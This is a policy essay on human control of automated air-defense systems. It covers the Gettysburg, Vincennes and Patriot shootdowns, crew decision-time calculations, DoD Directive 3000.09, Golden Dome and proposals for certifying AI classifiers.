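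Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, accepted some of the blame, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group from its equipment and lack of proficiency. Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left at the end of a standard two-year tour and notes that the public report doesn't say whether the Navy fired him for cause.

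### How tired were the crews?

The evidence that fatigue contributed to the shootdown is thin. Business Insider reports that investigators said it may have played a role. Task & Purpose quotes them as citing "physiological and psychological factors" that may have made it harder for the CIC team to understand what was happening. Neither statement gives hours of sleep or time on watch.

The workload in the Red Sea was heavy. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and more than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. Fortune (2024) reported that crews in earlier attacks sometimes had only seconds to decide. A senior Navy official said that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

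The clearest findings about fatigue concern the carrier Truman. Investigators cited fatigue in the ship's collision with a merchant vessel in February 2025. They also concluded that tired sailors had cut corners in maintaining the equipment that stops landing aircraft, which failed in May, and the Navy lost another jet. But those sailors were navigating a ship and repairing machinery, months into the deployment. The Gettysburg had been in the Red Sea for only a few days at the time of the shootdown.

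The vigilance research also fits this case poorly, because the CIC team had just changed over and was not waiting through a quiet shift for a rare signal. The new watch was presumably less tired than the old one, but it knew less about the battle and the equipment. Shortening watches to reduce fatigue makes these handovers more frequent.

### Was this a failure to supervise automation?

Investigators treated the launches as the captain's decisions, so the computer did not fire before anyone could stop it. It also did not misclassify the jets the way Patriot had misclassified the Tornado. "Unknown" was an accurate label for a track the system could not identify, and people mistook that track for a missile.

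Automation bias does not fit this case neatly, because the crew did not accept a wrong answer from the computer. They seem to have assumed that the computer would have identified the track as friendly if it were, which is still misplaced trust in automation.

The crew therefore failed mostly at supervising its sources of information. In the four-stage model, the errors occurred in acquiring and analyzing information, and requiring a person's consent at the decision stage did not correct them. A crew with much simpler equipment could have made the same mistake if no one had told it that friendly jets were still in the air. Working IFF would probably have prevented the shootdown, and a good handover or one clear message from the carrier might have too, so assigning automation a fixed share of the blame makes little sense.

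Other recent cases don't add much. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that its missiles missed because of a radar malfunction. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, but later reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter, so the case reveals little about supervised missile batteries. The loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026 reveals just as little, because U.S. Central Command attributed it to another American aircraft, according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*.

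### The Gettysburg and the Vincennes

| | Vincennes, 1988 | Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An Iranian airliner | Two American F/A-18s |
| What the crew believed | An F-14 was attacking | Cruise missiles were attacking |
| Other fighting | Gunboats, at the same time | Missiles and drones, earlier that night |
| Ship's data | Correct altitude, speed and IFF code | Faulty IFF and Link 16, and reduced radar coverage |
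| Main error about the track | People reported a descent that the data contradicted | People took an unidentified track for an enemy |
| Challenge from others | One officer suggested a commercial aircraft, without effect | Calls to stop went unheard or ignored |
| Decision to fire | The captain's | The captain's |
| Response | Research on decisions under stress, and proposals for better displays | Software repairs and training |

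Both crews expected an attack and interpreted an ambiguous track to fit that expectation. Both captains depended on teams that did not correct them. The largest difference is that the Vincennes crew had correct data but needed a better view of it, while the Gettysburg's crew needed a display that made clear when IFF had stopped working.

Voice communication also failed in both incidents. In 1988 the crew believed a false report, and in 2024 correct radio warnings did not stop the engagement.

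The Navy judged the two captains by different standards. In 1988 it asked mainly whether Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him, which Rochlin thought was the wrong question. In 2025 investigators judged Hodges's decision against the "totality of information available" to him. By that standard Rogers's decision was also wrong, since every console in his CIC could show the correct altitude.

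### Fifty-five million dollars and 15 initiatives

Navy officials told reporters in December 2025 that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in the Aegis system. The IFF problem extended beyond the Gettysburg. One officer said it existed "across the board" and that the software repairs were still under way. Other Aegis crews may therefore have been treating missing replies as evidence without knowing how weak that evidence was.

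The Navy also began 15 training initiatives, led by its center for surface and mine warfare. More training may not be enough, because investigators wrote that watchstanders had already been trained and certified in forceful backup, and the Navy had been teaching teams to volunteer information since the TADMUS trials of the 1990s. Either the certification did not measure whether a sailor would challenge a captain in combat, or sailors who had the skill did not use it with people they barely knew. More instruction might help with the first problem, but the second requires ships to train together, and the Gettysburg lost eight days of joint training because of a shortage of refueling ships.

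## How much time a crew has to stop an engagement

Anyone who wanted to stop the Gettysburg's second launch had about a minute after the first. The time a crew has to stop an engagement depends mainly on how far away it first sees the target and how fast the target is moving.

### The decision window

A ship has to hit an incoming missile before it comes too close for an interceptor to work. Some of the time before then goes to the interceptor's flight, and some to the radar and computer, which have to form a track, classify it and prepare a shot. The remainder is the decision window, the longest a crew can deliberate and still defend the ship:

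decision window = (detection range − minimum intercept range) / target speed − interceptor flight time − tracking and processing time

The curve of the Earth limits how far away a radar can detect a sea-skimming missile. A common approximation for this distance, in kilometers, is 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in meters. A radar 16 meters above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 4 meters from up to 24.7 km away.

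The example below adds a minimum intercept range of 3 km, 15 seconds of processing and an interceptor that flies at 900 meters per second. These are round numbers, not the specifications of Aegis or any other system.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Detection to minimum range | 72.3 s | 24.1 s |
| Interceptor flight to 3 km | 3.3 s | 3.3 s |
| Tracking and processing | 15 s | 15 s |
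| Decision window | 54 s | 5.8 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the crew's time to stop an engagement by almost 90%, because the interceptor and the computer still take the same amount of time. At about 1,180 meters per second, the crew has no time left. Raising the radar to 25 meters would add 14 seconds against the slower missile but less than five against the faster one. Cutting the processing time from 15 seconds to five would add ten seconds against either. Automating the early steps can therefore give people more time to decide, but those steps include classification, where the computer makes its most dangerous mistakes.

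The example assumes a single shot at the last useful moment. Most captains would want time for a second shot in case the first missed. If the crew needs five seconds to check the result of the first shot, the window against the slower missile falls to 43 seconds. Against the faster one, there isn't time for a second shot even if the crew decides instantly. Large raids also reduce the time available. If eight of the slower missiles arrive together and one officer considers them in turn, the officer has less than seven seconds for each.

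Crews usually have much more time with aircraft. On the same assumptions, a crew has about six minutes if the radar first detects an aircraft at 100 km and it is flying at 250 meters per second.

### What people can do in that time

The two estimates of the time available to the crew that shot down the Tornado, less than ten seconds and about a minute, happen to be close to the two windows in the table. Captain Rogers's crew tracked the airliner for seven minutes, but General Crist estimated that Rogers effectively had less than one of them. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the time a crew has, and other work can use up most of that time.

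Iraqi ballistic missiles were in the air longer. Bertuccelli gives six to seven minutes for the Al Hussein and three to four for the shorter-range Al Samoud. He also estimated how long a Patriot engagement took before the interceptor launched: 20 seconds to detect the missile, 10 to 60 seconds for the crew to verify and identify it, and 20 seconds to select a launcher and load the interceptor's data. The total of 50 to 100 seconds fits within either flight, but the crew can't use the whole flight because the missile must first come within the radar's view and the interceptor then needs time to reach it.

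Bertuccelli's figures are planning estimates, not measured reaction times. Laboratory studies provide some measurements, but for simpler tasks. Students in Dixon's study took 0.4 to 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alert, depending on their aid. Cadets in Kahn's study had seven or ten seconds for each aircraft and misidentified about a quarter of them in practice.

Neither study timed an air-defense crew taking over from a computer, and people who have only been monitoring a task are slower to intervene. The measurements still suggest that six seconds is enough time to press a button but not to find out whether a track's label is wrong. In 54 seconds, an officer who is already following the track could send another IFF query and ask another unit what it sees.

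### Consent, veto, abort and advance control

People can control an engagement at four points, and the time available at each is different. The table uses the same two missiles.

| Form of control | If the crew does nothing | Time at 300 m/s | Time at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent before launch | No interceptor leaves | 54 s | 6 s |
| Veto before launch | The system fires | 0 to 54 s | 0 to 6 s |
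| Abort in flight | The interceptor continues | 3 to 17 s | 3 to 6 s |
| Advance control through rules, zones and modes | The existing settings apply | Hours or longer | Hours or longer |

The crew's time to veto a launch depends on when the computer fires. If it fires as soon as it finishes processing, the crew has no time to veto the launch and can only abort. The interceptor then meets the slower missile after about 17 seconds, or the faster one after about six. If the computer waits until the last useful moment, the crew has the full decision window to veto the launch but only about three seconds to abort, and the ship gives up its second shot. Designers could therefore build a delay into automatic mode for slow targets, though this would weaken the defense somewhat.

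An abort takes time too, since someone has to notice the mistake, choose the right command and send it to the missile. A crew that wrongly aborts may not have time to fire again.

Requiring consent from someone outside the crew leaves even less time. Hawley says that requiring Air Force approval for every Patriot shot is often impractical against ballistic missiles because they arrive too quickly, and that the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight in 2003.

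Advance control avoids the time pressure. A captain can decide in the morning which kinds of tracks the computer may engage by itself, in which area and in which mode, and can discuss the choice with other officers. But the captain makes that choice before seeing the track that will later meet the conditions.

### Is the crew's control meaningful?

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts applied it to air defense by cataloguing 28 systems and examining four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They concluded that human control had become "meaningless" in some engagements, because the system's speed and complexity leave operators unable to deliberate, and that it had also lost meaning over the decades as designers gave more tasks to the computer.

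Bode and Watts argue that long use of air defense systems, which at least 89 militaries have, has made a minimal human role seem appropriate without anyone openly deciding that it should be. This change in expectations concerns them most. Diplomats could then agree on a standard of human control that everyday military practice had already weakened.

Bode and Watts propose three conditions for control in a particular engagement. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, must adequately understand the situation, and must be able to scrutinize the computer's choice instead of over-trusting it. The operator should also be able to abort the engagement. Bode and Watts give more weight to control at the moment of use than to earlier control, such as during development.

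Hawley's account supports their complaint about nominal control. American air defenses have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which he says no one has clearly defined. In his experience, officials accepted little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting it. He adds that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

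The evidence that air defense has changed what people find acceptable is less clear. At least one force, the Army, responded to its failures by giving people a larger role when it adopted Weapon Safe. Bode and Watts acknowledge that such failures led to some tactical changes, but say the failures did not make anyone reconsider whether to keep adding automation.

Defenders of automatic modes can reply that setting the conditions in advance is real control. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, make a version of this argument for orbital interceptors, which they think will need rules that people have written and rehearsed long before an attack. Their model is Israel's Home Front Command, which can issue a public warning within seconds of a radar detection, with no person in the chain. The comparison is weak in one important way, because a false warning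 sends people to shelters while a false engagement may kill someone. The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* raises another objection, that software applying rules written months earlier can act before any accountable person can reconstruct the decision.

The other defense is that saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive at once, leave no alternative. Work and Hawley both accept this. Hawley thinks people who supervise such a battle too closely could be overwhelmed, and that too little trust in the system would then be as much of a problem as too much.

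Both defenses are strong for the missile at 900 meters per second. No officer can scrutinize the computer's choice in six seconds, so a strict reading of Bode and Watts's conditions would forbid the only defense likely to work. Requiring someone to press a button would add little judgment. A rule written beforehand can do more. For example, a rule that covers only low tracks moving toward the ship at more than 600 meters per second excludes every airliner, as long as the radar measures speed correctly. Whoever writes the rule therefore has real control over which aircraft are at risk.

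The reasons for using automatic mode are much weaker for a single slow aircraft. With several minutes available, the crew can look for evidence that the computer lacks, and using automatic mode gives up that chance for little benefit. A large raid of slow missiles is closer to the case of a single fast target, because the crew has to divide its time among the missiles.

A crew can have enough time and still make a bad decision. In January 2024, a one-way attack drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, it arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and no one fired an interceptor. One-way attack drones are usually slow, so the main problem was probably telling the two drones apart rather than a lack of time.

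The hardest case for advance control is a slow aircraft that the computer takes for a fast missile. The Tornado was lost this way. Others had exercised advance control, but badly, by making the criteria and rules too broad. Bode and Watts's first condition would help most here, because commanders who know that the computer confuses descending jets with missiles can narrow the criteria or require consent to fire along the jets' route home.

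### What officials say about Golden Dome

The same argument now applies to Golden Dome, President Trump's program to defend the United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Officials have said a lot about automation but little about who would decide to fire.

In March 2025 General Frank Lozano, who was responsible for the Army's missile programs, described a plan to define what operators now do at each terminal, identify the data behind their decisions and then write AI software to process that data, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025). A contractor quoted by Defense One (2025) wanted to move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and reduce the number needed for fire control from a dozen to "two men in a can". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the short timelines require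 command systems that make decisions without human input, as Sherman (2025) reports in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, told senators in April 2026 that he would automate the network and use AI to get "a better fire control solution". No witness at the hearing explained what part a person would play in the decision to fire, and none of the three senators present asked, according to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). General Gregory Guillot, who leads the command responsible for homeland defense, has described a single screen on which operators could follow a threat from launch to its final approach and bring in sensors and weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium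 Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. His description implies that operators would have an active role, but not necessarily that they would have to approve each shot.

Guetlein was more specific on September 14, 2026. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote him as saying that the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move toward "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. They support the program, but say that no one has been assigned to make that change. They want to know who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the computer then takes over, and what happens if an enemy learns how to trigger the change.

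Another difficulty is that missiles are just as fast in peacetime as in war. This matters most for boost-phase interception, which means hitting a missile while its engines are still burning. *The "Golden Dome"* (Lamb 2026), by a physicist critical of the idea, gives about 170 seconds as the typical burn time of a solid-fuel intercontinental missile. Lamb notes that one launched from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. A space-based system probably couldn't fire for the first 45 seconds, even automatically, and would usually need at least 30 more to establish that the rocket was a missile on an attack path. That would usually leave no more than 75 of the 150 seconds for the interceptor to reach the missile.

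Lamb calculates that a system with 30 seconds for assessment would need 4,000 orbiting interceptors to defend the continental United States against one such missile, and 40,000 against ten. Giving a person another 30 seconds to decide would raise the number for a single missile to a roughly estimated 11,000, because each interceptor would have 45 seconds to reach the missile instead of 75 and could cover only about 36% of the area. Including the time an interceptor takes to accelerate would push the number higher.

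Under full human control in peacetime, someone would therefore have to approve a boost-phase shot within seconds, or the shot would often come too late. But peacetime is also when a rocket is most likely to be a satellite launch or a test, and Lamb warns that having so little time to decide would increase the risk of firing by mistake.

The United States may never build this layer. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reports that Guetlein told a House subcommittee on April 15, 2026 that the program will not produce space-based interceptors if they aren't affordable and scalable. The Space Force is still paying 12 companies to develop prototypes by 2028. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, so crews that intercept it after its engines stop could have minutes to consent to a shot.

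## Air-defense lessons in weapons policy and AI decision support, 2012–2026

The Pentagon has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, when Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers design, testing, training and use, and many of its clauses seem to address what went wrong with Patriot in 2003.

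### What the directive requires

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve every shot.

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 classifies weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is "operator-supervised" if it is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. By these definitions, Patriot is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode and a semi-autonomous one in semi-automatic mode.

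Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon's computer may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank them and time the shot. A battery whose computer misidentifies a Tornado as a missile is therefore still semi-autonomous as long as a person authorizes the launch. The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by whether a person makes the decision to engage, but the Tornado loss began with a classification error.

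The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that find their target after launch, if crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the intended target is in the seeker's view. If Hawley is right that the interceptor that killed Lieutenant White was fired at a false track and then homed on his jet, the assumption that only the intended target would be in view was wrong in that case.

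### The exemption for defensive systems

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt if they select only materiel targets. Automatic mode on Aegis and Patriot fits this description closely.

The Department of Defense's 2012 version already allowed such systems for local defense, as long as they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to networked defense, in which the weapon can be some distance from what it protects, and to the defense of uncrewed vehicles. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the change for uncrewed vehicles made it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

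The limit to materiel targets does little to protect pilots, since crewed aircraft also count as materiel. The exemption removes only the senior review, and the rules on testing, training and displays still apply.

There is a reasonable case for the exemption, since navies and armies have decades of experience with automated air and missile defense, and a ship under missile attack has few alternatives. But the exemption also covers modifications. If engineers replaced Patriot's classification rules with a machine-learning model, and the Army still used the system only for the exempted kind of defense, the change would not need senior approval.

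### Which clauses answer Patriot's failures

The table matches requirements in the 2023 text with problems from the 2003 losses. The matches are an interpretation, because the directive doesn't explain where its clauses came from.

| Requirement | Problem in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform | An order to bring launchers to ready let the computer fire, and the officer who gave it may not have known that |
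| Training must cover the limits of the system's autonomy in realistic conditions | Tests had revealed misclassifications, but crews did not learn of them |
| Testing must be realistic and look for unanticipated behavior | Displays showed missiles that did not exist, and the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce them |
| The services must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests | Crews faced nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights |
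| New operating states need their own testing | Commanders combined automatic mode with launchers in standby |

The last match is less exact than the others because the clause covers changes to the system, and in 2003 the commanders changed a procedure but not the software.

The directive names neither Patriot nor Aegis. The closest it comes to discussing them is its definition of failure, which lists human error, faulty human-machine interaction and degraded communications among the causes. The 2012 text had a similar list, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The definition adds that reducing failures does not mean never engaging targets. In signal detection terms, it allows for some mistaken shots because a criterion strict enough to rule them all out would let missiles through.

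According to the introduction to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023), Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the directive. He later wrote at length about the Patriot losses, and the research institute where he works published Hawley's *Patriot Wars*. These connections make it plausible that the Patriot experience influenced the directive, but these writings came after it, and any safety engineer might have asked for clear displays and realistic tests.

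Written requirements did not guarantee compliance. The services have had to train operators in a system's limits since 2012, yet the Pentagon's test office still listed better Patriot training among its unmet recommendations in 2016. The directive requires "transparent feedback on system status", but almost two years after the revision, the watch team on the Gettysburg did not know that the ship's IFF had failed.

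Outsiders can't easily check compliance either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials did not discuss which weapons had gone through the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked the department to make the reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

### The order to rewrite it

The requirement for human judgment in the use of weapons became a political dispute in 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon AI memo from January had "apparently" removed it. The word "apparently" is important because the directive containing the requirement was still in place to be amended in June.

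On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the directive every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, the removal of "unnecessary barriers", and systems that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, the kind of supervisory control that Patriot crews were supposed to have in 2003.

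The deadline passed on September 3. By early December there appeared to be no public report of whether the department had issued an update, so the 2023 text is the latest available for comparison.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by the recommendations of AI decision aids. He also asked about adversaries who might manipulate a hastily fielded system into attacking friendly forces or civilians so that a host country would expel American troops. A classifier that mistakes friendly aircraft for missiles would be an obvious weakness for an enemy to exploit, although the 2003 losses happened without enemy interference.

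A Senate panel approved its own framework specifying what human judgment requires, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Systems would have to allow supervision and termination, give controllers adequate monitoring data, provide a fail-safe route to manual control and keep records of how they selected targets. Such records would have been useful in 2003, when the battalion's data recorders were reportedly not working. Manual control is a less realistic requirement, because no one can guide an interceptor to a ballistic missile by hand.

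The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only advises a crew. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would extend it to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. The record of air defense supports some extension of this kind. In the Vincennes, Tornado and Gettysburg shootdowns, people decided to fire, but the worst errors came earlier, in identifying the aircraft.

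### Aegis and Patriot at the United Nations

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Aegis and Patriot come up in these talks because they are among the few weapons with automatic modes to have been used in war.

Opponents of a broad ban on autonomous weapons, including the United States, cite supervised automatic defenses as a precedent. Militaries have relied on these systems for decades, so a treaty that prohibited every weapon able to select its own targets would outlaw equipment that protects ships and bases. Robert Work makes a version of this argument in his defense of the automatic modes, written for the policy debate.

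The International Committee of the Red Cross counts some air defense systems as autonomous weapons already in use and treats the limits on them as a model. These systems fire at objects and usually cover a small area for a limited time, with someone able to switch them off. The committee's 2021 position would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects no one can adequately predict. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration and situation, and require supervision that allows timely intervention.

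Critics cite the same systems as evidence that supervision fails. Bode and Watts wrote their study of air defense for this debate and argued that states should not treat existing practice as the standard for meaningful human control.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Aegis and Patriot show that automatic defense can be useful and that a supervisor is a weak safeguard against a wrong classification. Limits on where, when and at what such a system may fire are probably a stronger safeguard. More than a thousand airliners a week crossed the Gulf in 1988, so it was hardly the confined setting that makes the precedent reassuring. The Vincennes is still an awkward example for either side, because people chose to fire.

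The Patriot losses are also an imperfect example for the talks, because the law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, and the dead in 2003 were military aircrew killed by their own side. Their deaths are evidence about whether supervision works, but a treaty could protect civilians well and still do little to prevent fratricide.

Human Rights Watch urged governments meeting in Geneva in March 2026 to resist the Pentagon's change of direction. The experts' group was due to report to the treaty's review conference that November. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block stricter wording if it regards its air defenses as proof that supervision is adequate.

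### What studies of AI advice add

A November 2024 study of automation bias from Georgetown's CSET describes the US Army's approach to Patriot as a bias toward the system and the US Navy's approach to Aegis as a bias toward the human. Since the two systems do similar work, the study attributes much of the difference to training, doctrine and command. It recommends qualification standards for users and regular reviews of an organization's policies as its technology changes.

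The contrast agrees with Hawley's account of Patriot units. But the two organizations have different missions and equipment, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in outcomes came from culture. A month after the study appeared, the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The shootdown doesn't refute the study, since the computer had not mislabeled the jet, but a service that keeps its captains in charge can still trust its equipment too much.

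Michael Horowitz, who explained the 2023 revision of the directive to Breaking Defense (2023) as a Pentagon official, also ran experiments on how people respond to AI advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did much the same aircraft-identification task as the West Point cadets.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most.

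If the same holds for air-defense crews, a short course on AI could make them more trusting without improving their judgment. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared people who already differed in what they knew and did not train anyone. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowing that a particular classifier confuses descending jets with missiles.

Official trials have mostly measured the quality of the advice. In 2025 the U.S. Air Force tested AI aids for battle managers, whose work directing aircraft is related to that of a missile crew. According to the Air Force, the best software in one trial produced plans that were 97% viable, compared with 48% for people working without it. Those people took about 19 minutes, and the software was up to 90% faster.

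These large differences suggest that a crew with such an aid could consider more options in the time it has. However, the 97% figure is for the best software, and it doesn't measure whether a person would notice the other 3%. An officer who received 200 such plans in a night would get about six bad ones. Finding them would be a hard vigilance task, because a bad plan may look as plausible as a good one. A trial for air-defense crews would need to include deliberately wrong recommendations and measure how many the crews rejected.

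### From written rules to learned ones

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in a policy paper that machine learning makes the lessons of Aegis and Patriot more urgent. Engineers wrote the rules in those systems, so they can in principle trace why an input produced a particular output. A machine-learning model learns its rules from examples, and its designers may not be able to explain why it classified a track as it did.

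Such a model can also fail without warning when conditions differ from those in its training data. The paper gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in images. It had been trained mainly on Middle Eastern imagery and did poorly in Ukraine until its developers added images from Ukraine. An enemy can also corrupt the training data or alter an object so that the model misidentifies it.

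The paper draws a real contrast with older systems but makes them sound easier to understand than they were. An engineer with the code and the data may have been able to trace Patriot's rules, but to a crew with a minute to decide, its label was as opaque as a neural network's would be. Even investigators with months to work disagreed about what the radars had detected before White's death.

Much of the earlier research therefore applies to learned classifiers. If friendly tracks outnumber enemy ones by thousands to one, most tracks labeled hostile can be mislabeled, whether a person wrote the classification rules or a model learned them in training. Crews will still lose vigilance and rarely learn whether a label was right. A learned classifier might make fewer mistakes, which would help more than any plausible improvement in the crew.

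After the Tornado loss, the RAF board could recommend narrower criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. A learned model may have no such criteria to edit, so its developers would have to retrain it, which can fix one error but introduce another.

An update that reduces a classifier's errors can therefore increase the number the crew misses. Suppose an old classifier mislabels 40 friendly aircraft in a war, and 36 of those are descending jets with broken transponders. The crew knows about this weakness and catches 90% of those 36 errors, but only 25% of the other four, so it misses between six and seven. An update then halves the number of errors to 20, but they no longer follow a pattern the crew knows, so the crew catches only 25% of them and misses 15.

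The directive calls for AI that developers can reprogram rapidly and requires new testing after changes to make sure that safety features still work, but it calls for the services to review training only "periodically". Patriot software took years to go from one version to the next, and training still lagged. If a model changed every month, a crew's knowledge of its weaknesses could almost always be out of date, unless each update came with a short account of what the model now gets wrong and some practice at catching those errors.

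### Certification and the five-second rule

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to show that its AI meets standards for robustness, oversight, verification, explainability and privacy. A standardized document would list the system's tests, training data, suitable uses and known ways it fails. The group argues that once a system is in service, the conditions for overseeing it are largely fixed.

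The list of known failures is the most useful part. A document passed along with the system, from the supplier to the instructors, could have helped Patriot crews learn about the misclassifications seen in tests, but only if someone had the job of turning it into training.

Certifying a system before a contract exists is a weakness because there may be no finished display or trained crew yet. Certification can then test the classifier but hardly the people who will supervise it. The group calls the main risks "upstream design problems, not operator problems", which is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Army shortened training and taught its crews to trust the system.

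Demonstrating a low error rate also takes a lot of data. For at least half of a classifier's hostile labels to be right at the 2003 ratio of friends to enemies, it can mislabel at most about one friend in 4,000. To show this with 95% confidence, a supplier would have to run about 12,000 independent friendly tracks without an error. Replaying recorded flights makes such a test practical, and the supplier could repeat it after each update. But the recordings would have to resemble the next war, and the false tracks of 2003 appeared when many batteries were operating near one another, which few earlier recordings would have captured.

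Certification before the contract is therefore a useful first filter, to be followed by tests with real crews before fielding and after any update that changes the pattern of errors. The defense act for 2026 may provide part of this process. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it requires a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's AI models and guidelines for buying new ones.

The group's other proposal would legally require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The group bases this partly on a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them, a very different task from identifying an aircraft. The rule would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew that shot it down had more than five seconds, by most readings of the evidence, and chose to fire. The rule would also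 exclude time-critical defensive systems, so it would probably not apply to Patriot, the source of much of the group's evidence that supervision fails.
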